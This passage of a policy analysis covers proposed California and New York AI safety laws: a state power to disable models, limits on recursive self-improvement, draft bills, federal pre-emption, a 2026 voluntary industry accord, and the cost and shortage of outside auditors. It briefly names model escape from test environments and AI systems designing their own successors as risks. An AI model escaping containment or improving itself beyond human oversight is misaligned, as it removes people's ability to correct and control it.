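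This proposal revives part of SB 1047 and the objection that nobody can easily disable copies of a model running on other people's servers. Al Bayan reports that the state's advisers concede this. The power to disable a model would work best when one company runs the model on computers it controls.

After each shutdown, OES would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Other developers could then learn what went wrong and check their own systems. This would serve the purpose of the information-sharing pledge better than SB 53's confidential reports do, but only after an emergency serious enough for the state to intervene.

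The other new power would let the state limit the use of AI to develop AI if this created a material risk of catastrophe. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the report says, as quoted in *Newsom*, published by the campaign site AI Special Session. The campaign wants the cap now because it fears the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act.

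The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, published eight days before the state's, is more cautious. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench ineffective rules and acting late can leave society exposed. They value SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Their summary gives California three further tasks:

- Strengthen the system for evaluating and assessing models, which corresponds to the pledge on red-teaming.
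- Make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which corresponds to the pledge on information sharing.
- Respond to recursive self-improvement, which none of the four pledges covers.

Their question about how much detail frameworks should include matters for the other two pledges, because a framework is where the public can read about a company's tests and its protection of model weights.

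The two reports differ partly on timing. Ziosi and colleagues want better evidence and better evaluators to guide future rules, while the state's advisers think California can start setting standards now. The July attack supports the advisers' view on containment, because it showed that the danger is real. The case for gathering evidence first is stronger for biological risks, where outsiders still see mostly companies' own summaries.

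Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, helped lead the 2025 California Report and worked on Carnegie's report. He told CalMatters that Anthropic was encouraged to see the state's recommendations move the conversation forward on independent evaluation, but his statement did not endorse every proposal in them.

### Draft bills in Sacramento and plans in Albany

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). A week later he spoke of laws that could pass in the next few months. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he planned another executive order in the meantime so state agencies could begin the administrative work.

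Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, which Jefferson Public Radio calls the first of its kind. McNerney, who wrote California's voluntary scheme for outside testing, has proposed a bill that would set safety standards and make such testing mandatory.

A special session would let the new laws take effect at once. The new legislature meets on 7 December, so the decision to call a special session probably falls to the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra. He has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but has called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on". Legislators may therefore change the proposals considerably before any of them binds developers.

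New York's plans are less specific. In September, Governor Hochul said the state was considering extensions to the RAISE Act, including kill switches, according to Infobae. DIGIT will publish yearly reports that recommend changes to the act. Compulsory outside tests or a shutdown power would almost certainly need a new statute.

### Federal pre-emption and the September accord

A federal law could override much of this, including SB 53. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought a uniform national policy and discouraged states from regulating AI, but it cannot repeal SB 53 on its own. Broadband Breakfast reported that Senator Wiener called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing while telling states to do nothing either. He suggested SB 53 as a good national standard. Voters have since elected him to Congress, where he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation.

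If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, every large developer in the country would have to publish a framework, but the newer proposals would be at risk. Illinois could lose its yearly audits, and California could not require outside tests. A federal law that let states exceed its requirements would avoid this.

The White House returned to voluntary promises in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

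The accord covers more oversight within the company than the 2023 text, which mentioned neither auditors nor boards. It compares less favourably on testing. The independent experts in the 2023 text were supposed to attack a model and find its weaknesses. An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and so could approve a company whose procedures required very little testing.

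Like the 2023 commitments, the accord is voluntary, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it. But if a large developer falsely told the public that it followed the accord's controls on catastrophic risk, California's Attorney General could treat this under SB 53 as a misleading statement about how it manages that risk.

### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics of compulsory audits can point to their cost, conflicts between state rules and a shortage of qualified auditors. Cost is the weakest of these objections for the companies concerned. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and a far smaller share at Google or Meta. A delayed launch could cost more than the audit itself. The governor's office describes the baseline standards as applying to "all AI companies". Extending the audit duty that widely would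 require lighter rules for smaller developers, because audits would be a heavier burden for them.

The November report proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. This design is questionable while outside testing remains voluntary, because only companies that choose to be tested would pay the surcharge.

Conflicting rules are a larger problem for audits than for deadlines. A company that had to report an incident within 48 hours in California and 72 in New York could comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. But if California accepted only auditors it had licensed, and Illinois set different conditions for auditors, a company might have to pay for two audits of the same model. The states could solve this by recognising each other's auditors. Lehane's 2025 proposal to let companies follow federal or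 international guidelines instead would also solve it, but a company could then choose the weakest rules available.

The shortage of auditors is the most serious of the three objections. Only a few organisations can test frontier models well, and Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries, as well as California, want mandatory audits. The state's timetable makes the shortage worse. If a law passed in a special session required outside tests immediately, developers might have no designated organisation to hire. The criteria for designation are not due until May 2027, and the agency would then have to consider applications.

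A later starting date, like the one in Illinois, would give new organisations time to form and hire staff. Legislators could also begin with tests for the few most serious risks, such as biological weapons and a model's escape from a test environment, and add other tests as more auditors qualify.

Increasing the number of auditors would not necessarily make them more independent. Letting the state assign auditors, as the November report suggests, would reduce the pressure on them to please the companies that hire them. Auditors placed on site, an option Newsom raised in September, could see problems that a visitor would miss, but they might also find it harder to report people they work with every day to the state.
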